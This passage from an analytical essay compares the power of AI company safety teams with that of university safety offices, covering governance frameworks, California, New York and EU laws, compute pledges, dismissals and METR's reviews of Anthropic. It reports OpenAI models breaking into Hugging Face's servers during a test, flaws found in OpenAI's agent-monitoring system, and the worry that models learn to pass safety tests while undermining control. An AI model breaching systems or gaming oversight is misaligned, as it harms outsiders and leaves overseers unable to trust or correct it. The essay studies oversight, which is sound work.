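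Unlike OpenAI's advisers, the forum can refuse a release. A safety team benefits from this power only if its members sit on the forum or the forum usually follows their advice. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the framework's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

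| Who | Formal power | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Release, and development of Critical models |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Final decision, which the board can reverse | The same |
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | Expected to pause activity they cannot clear in 30 minutes | Training, testing and some internal use |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Veto | Release, and probably development |
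| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Joint decision with the chief executive | Training and release |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approval | Release |

### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. None of these laws gives a safety officer the power to halt work, whereas federal rules give that power to radiation safety officers in hospitals.

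California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks for reporting a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

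OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level may not be legally enforceable, even though SB 53 requires the company to follow a published framework. The promise is in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI designates a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under SB 53. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it does not repeat the instruction to halt development. California would therefore probably find it easier to penalise a reckless release than a reckless training run.

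The document is also vague about responsibility. It names a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as the responsible party for California. An inspector who asked who could have stopped a model would get much the same answer the EPA got at Eastern University in 1999.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. Its proposals would require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened. An expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The monitoring rule would fill a gap whatever OpenAI's motive.

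New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, but it does not add similar whistleblower protections.

The federal government opposes both state laws. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that an executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a way for the US attorney general to sue states over AI laws and tied some federal funding to their AI legislation. The order also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override state ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

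The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about who is responsible for what. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose AI since August 2026. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking it independently. The executive who monitors the work cannot also run the research or product work that creates the risk. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against staff who report such risks to the authorities, and not to proceed with a model whose risks they have found unacceptable.

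A safety team can use these rules to demand a budget and an executive who isn't rushing to release the product, but the company decides which risks are acceptable. According to OpenAI's public summary, its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code and the subsidiary's board has oversight. The summary does not identify the executive who does the monitoring.

### The government's say before release

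The US government has recently gained more influence over releases than any of these laws give it. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create any licensing or permission requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it cut off all public access to both models until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported the administration had cleared the model for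 a broad launch.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence requirement. His think tank often criticises the Trump administration, and he offers no direct proof that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. The inference is still reasonable, since OpenAI got the request within two weeks of Anthropic losing its best products. In terms of the enforcement pyramid, the government had first used a sanction near the top, which probably made its later, polite request much more persuasive.

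The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. A safety team cannot easily warn its managers that a model will fail a government review if only a small group knows the standard.

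Officials with early access also receive a model only after the company has trained it, and by then its staff may have used it for months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company, so a review before release would not have prevented the break-in.

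## Whether AI safety teams bargain from the same position

A university safety office has to persuade professors because nobody at the university can easily give them orders, whereas an AI company's executives can give orders to their researchers. For example, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models in August 2026, the researchers had to wait two weeks. So if a safety team at an AI company can't get a dangerous practice changed, the most likely reason is that the company's leaders don't want to change it or haven't decided whether to.

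This is the main difference between the two kinds of safety staff, and it can be tested against events. If researchers' independence were the obstacle, research teams would keep ignoring their leaders' safety decisions, as Eastern's laboratories did. If the leaders' priorities are the obstacle, a safety team should get what it needs soon after the leaders want it to, and not much before.

### Executives who can give orders

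A university's inspectors and professors usually share no boss below the most senior administrators. At OpenAI, safety-minded researchers and a more commercial team both reported to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that she often had to settle arguments between them. Eastern's safety staff had nobody like that to go to. But a shared boss helps only the side she agrees with, and Murati was also responsible for launching products.

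Researchers have some power over executives. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned to the job within five days. Three directors who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

The employees' threat to leave was like the one a well-funded professor can make to a dean. A chief executive planning an unpopular safety measure would have to consider it too, because competitors would gladly hire the people who left. But the employees used it to bring an executive back, which isn't evidence that they would have resisted his orders on safety. The August 2026 pause, which went ahead, is better evidence of whether employees would resist such orders.

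Leaders may also feel that competitors leave them little choice. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its computing power and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed. A safety team with better evidence might persuade an executive who thinks a risk is small. It can't do much about an executive who already agrees but won't act until competitors do, because getting them all to act takes a rule or agreement that covers every company.

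Despite competition, leaders have at least some room to act. Cotra, who works at METR, noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. They did this without an industry-wide agreement.

### Twenty per cent of the computing power

A university safety office does its job without a professor's money or equipment. AI safety research often needs large numbers of the same chips that companies use to train new models and serve customers, so the safety team has to ask leadership for something that other teams want just as much.

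In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher.

The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 would be a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If the total tripled, the pledged amount would be less than 7% of it. OpenAI also didn't specify in the announcement how much the team would get each year.

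Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture and processes "have taken a back seat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team within days and spread its members across other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

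This fits the view that leaders' priorities are the main obstacle. The company decided who got the chips, so no independent researcher could refuse to hand them over. But OpenAI never published the team's actual allocation, so the claim that it broke the pledge depends on accounts from people unhappy with the outcome.

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and that research and development led by AI itself used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by a certain date rather than of one week's research computing. Anthropic's figure also depends on what it counts as safety work.

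An outside check would have helped. METR, an independent evaluator, had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

The company also depends on its safety team, though less visibly. Its own framework and California law require test results and reports before it releases a new model, so it needs someone to produce them. Eastern's radiation staff gained influence from a similar dependence by removing waste that researchers needed to get rid of. A safety team that runs the tests a product team is waiting for may be able to do the same. Its influence is less secure, however, because executives can give the testing to someone else. OpenAI moved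 the head of its Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 and later divided the team's work among several groups.

### Seeing the work, and proving that it is dangerous

An inspector who visits a chemistry laboratory twice a year will miss most of what happens there. AI research happens on computers that can record everything, so a company's safety team could in principle see far more of the work than any university safety office. Students at Texas Tech could make a hundred times their PIs' limit of an explosive without telling anyone, but an engineer would find it much harder to hide a training run that used thousands of the company's chips.

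The recording has to work, though. Bot Mutiny summarises a three-week test by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

Even a safety team that can see the work may not know whether it is dangerous. Cotra argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies test for this, but it is hard to tell whether a model that does well is safe or has learned during training to do well on such tests. A safety researcher can read every log and still be unable to show an executive that the company should hold a model back.

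Eastern's radiation staff could prove contamination with a Geiger counter, but its biosafety officers had no comparable tool. AI companies have similar tools for hacking, such as the test OpenAI used to compare Astra with an earlier model. Safety teams are closer to the biosafety officers' position on the risk that people lose control of AI. If the comparison holds, they should win more arguments about hacking than about loss of control. The August pause, which was about hacking, is consistent with this.

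### Standing among the researchers

Safety researchers at frontier companies often have the same training as the people building the models, and some have more prestige. Few people at OpenAI could have introduced Sutskever the way the professor at Eastern introduced Mike, the radiation specialist. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is now Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. AI safety teams are clearly better off than university safety offices on this condition.

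However, Superalignment's high standing did not get it its chips. Its leader, Sutskever, had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman, as Woo and Palazzolo recall in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. His recent defeat may have left the team in a weaker position than its expertise deserved. Still, the reported refusals are what one would expect if technical respect helps safety researchers convince colleagues but does much less to change a budget.

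Standing can also bring conflicting loyalties, since a co-founder who oversees safety usually has a large financial stake in the company. In November 2026, Anthropic removed evidence from an outside assessment. McCandlish acknowledged in a post, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that this made the work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The argument may well be right, and there is a safety case for it because faster competitors would make slowing down harder, but McCandlish was speaking for both the company's secrets and its safety policy.

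### Who can lose their job

Tenure protects a professor who ignores a safety officer. The officer doesn't have tenure, but the professor can't fire the officer. At an AI company, the executives a safety researcher most needs to persuade can fire the researcher.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October there were reports that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later both sides gave public accounts, which the Associated Press reported in a story ABC News ran as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

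OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what they had done.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

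Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if it had also dismissed other employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

The dismissals may affect other safety staff whichever account is true. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI talked about their case had made people less willing to disagree openly. Dent (2026) also reports this worry in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Someone who has to brief an outside evaluator will want to know exactly what she may say, and if the company doesn't tell her, saying less is safest for her career.

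Talking privately to an inspector, as Braithwaite saw people do in nursing homes and coal mines, is one of the best tools a weak safety officer has. It would be much riskier at a company where someone could lose their job for talking to the evaluator in the wrong way. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't help, because it protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator like METR.

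OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In 2024 it fired two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that he had also annoyed managers by raising security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his firing. Early in 2026 it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

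These cases, all from one company, show that a safety researcher there has nothing like tenure and that the company can dismiss her without publishing its evidence. They don't establish that the company punishes people for raising safety concerns.

Safety researchers have a kind of security that most university inspectors lack, because competitors want to hire them. Leike joined Anthropic in the same month he left OpenAI. A well-known researcher can also embarrass a company by resigning, as he did, whereas few newspapers would report the resignation of a university's chemical hygiene officer. But a researcher can use this leverage only once, and leaving weakens the team that remains. Fortune reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had left earlier, told Fortune that people trying to publish research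 on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was fit to publish.

### Launch dates and spare time

Eastern's coordinators solved the drain problem because they had unscheduled time. Safety teams at AI companies often work to a launch date instead. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to launch on time. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

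Faster development increases the time pressure on safety teams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases a model every 24 weeks and thorough testing takes 8 weeks. The safety team has 16 weeks left for everything else, such as following up a strange result nobody asked about. If the company starts releasing a model every 12 weeks and testing still takes 8, only 4 weeks remain. Doubling the pace has cut the team's remaining time per model by three quarters. AI can speed up testing too, and a team that automates half the work gets some of that time back, but automated tests only cover problems someone has already thought of.

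Companies have sometimes delayed releases for safety work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after what it described as six months of work to make it safer. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, saying the company needed time for more safety tests because it couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it on 5 August. The Astra pause, a year later, also affected training.

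These delays confirm that safety work can change a schedule, which many university safety offices would envy. It is much harder to tell how much the safety teams influenced the decisions. In each case the company announced a decision by its leaders, and an outsider can't see whether the safety team had asked for a delay twice as long or whether the executives had worried first. A useful test would be a release that a safety team delayed against the chief executive's wishes, but none of these cases clearly fits.

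### Interviews with ethics and safety staff

Some technology companies employ people to bring AI ethics into product development, which is related to the work of AI safety teams. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and her colleagues interviewed about two dozen of these workers. They found that what product teams did had become separated from company policies, much as university laboratories are only loosely coupled to the university's rules.

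Ali and colleagues identified several obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics staff struggled to get attention if they might cause a delay. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to express in numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff needed. Workers who raised problems anyway took a personal risk, and those from marginalised backgrounds took a greater one.

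The finding about reorganisations matters most for the comparison with Eastern, because Eastern's radiation staff built their relational authority over years of visits to the same laboratories. A safety researcher whose product team dissolves every few months has to start again with each new team, and can't build up the favours and local knowledge that made researchers listen to Eastern's staff.

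Two other studies from the same period support parts of this account. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations and found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, and found that even engineers with a fairly strong position at work often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns, partly because of precarious personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives.

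Most of the people in these studies did not work on catastrophic risks at frontier AI companies, where safety staff tend to have more prestige and better job offers. The studies are also a few years old, and the field has changed enormously since. Their results on launches and reorganisations probably still apply, since OpenAI's safety staff have experienced both, but their results on status are less likely to apply.

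### An inspector who needs permission

Eastern's coordinators could point out that the EPA was coming back. Safety teams at AI companies have begun to get outside reviewers too, but those reviewers can work only with the companies' consent. METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented example.

METR began by reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed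 that review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR then got much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people.

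METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could report that it had relied on redacted evidence and list the kinds involved, but readers can't check the conclusion.

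The differences between the public and private versions of the August report reveal more about bargaining. In public, Anthropic had said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

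METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. The timing suggests that the review influenced the disclosure, although Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

A review like this can strengthen a safety team even if the reviewer cannot punish anyone. Someone inside Anthropic who wants a blunter sentence in the next public report can now argue that METR will read the private version and point out how the public one differs. Eastern's coordinators used the EPA's return visit in much the same way.

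The EPA, however, could take Eastern to court and didn't need the university's permission to inspect. Even the Chemical Safety Board, which can't fine anyone, didn't give Texas Tech a veto over its findings. But Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

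Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most critical findings about the August report. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write that its host might have missed its own warning threshold, so those findings answer part of the objection, but not the point about authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain in public, and Anthropic's safety team could no longer argue that someone else is watching.

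### The people who bear the harm

Laboratory accidents mostly injure people in the laboratory, which gives scientists a personal reason to be careful. AI accidents can harm outsiders from the start. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test run by OpenAI.

On this condition a safety team looks worse off than a university safety office, but it may not always be, for two reasons. First, a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product and a bad research tool, so researchers have their own reasons to fix some of the same faults, much as cell biologists clean their hoods to protect their cells. Second, the worst outcomes that AI researchers discuss would also harm the researchers themselves, whereas nobody at Eastern thought a badly labelled waste bottle might kill everyone. Cotra describes a number of researchers and industry leaders who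 had come to think the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon.

Fear of a shared catastrophe may still be a weak motive from day to day. Each researcher gets credit for a better model now, but bears only a tiny part of a risk that many companies are creating together. A researcher who slows down alone gives up the credit and barely reduces the risk. Each company faces the same problem, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

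Including outsiders among the inspectors could help. Anthropic says it is in early discussions about outside evaluation with several organisations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face has good reason to ask awkward questions, because another developer's models have already broken into its systems.

### What letters and interviews leave out

Huising and Silbey learned how Eastern worked by sitting in on meetings for years. The evidence about safety teams at AI companies comes largely from resignation posts, leaked complaints, corporate statements and reviews that the company could edit. These sources show that a dispute happened and what each side wanted the public to believe, but they are poor evidence of how often a safety researcher asks for a change and simply gets it.

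The bias probably makes safety teams look weaker than they are, because small successes, such as a product manager agreeing to wait three days, don't prompt open letters. At Eastern, a study based on complaints that reached managers would have almost completely missed the radiation staff, who settled complaints inside the laboratory.

Public accounts are also biased in the other direction, because people who still work at a company have reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they later criticised the company. The people who speak publicly are therefore unusually unhappy or secure, and those who gave up quietly aren't represented.

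Interviews fill some of these gaps, because an interviewer can promise anonymity and ask about ordinary weeks as well as crises. But people do not always know what makes them effective. Eastern's managers attributed the coordinators' success to individual talent, and an interviewer who spoke only to them would have reported that explanation.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic and saw nonpublic documents, which is closer to fieldwork than reading resignation letters. But they were studying how fast the models were improving, and they conducted only fifteen interviews. Huising conducted 61 and also spent months following safety specialists around. The best way to find out whether safety researchers or their executives are the ones saying "don't bother me" would be for an ethnographer with METR's access to watch what happens when a safety researcher asks for more chips,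 who speaks in the meeting before a launch, and whether an engineer who gets a worrying test result calls the safety team or waits.
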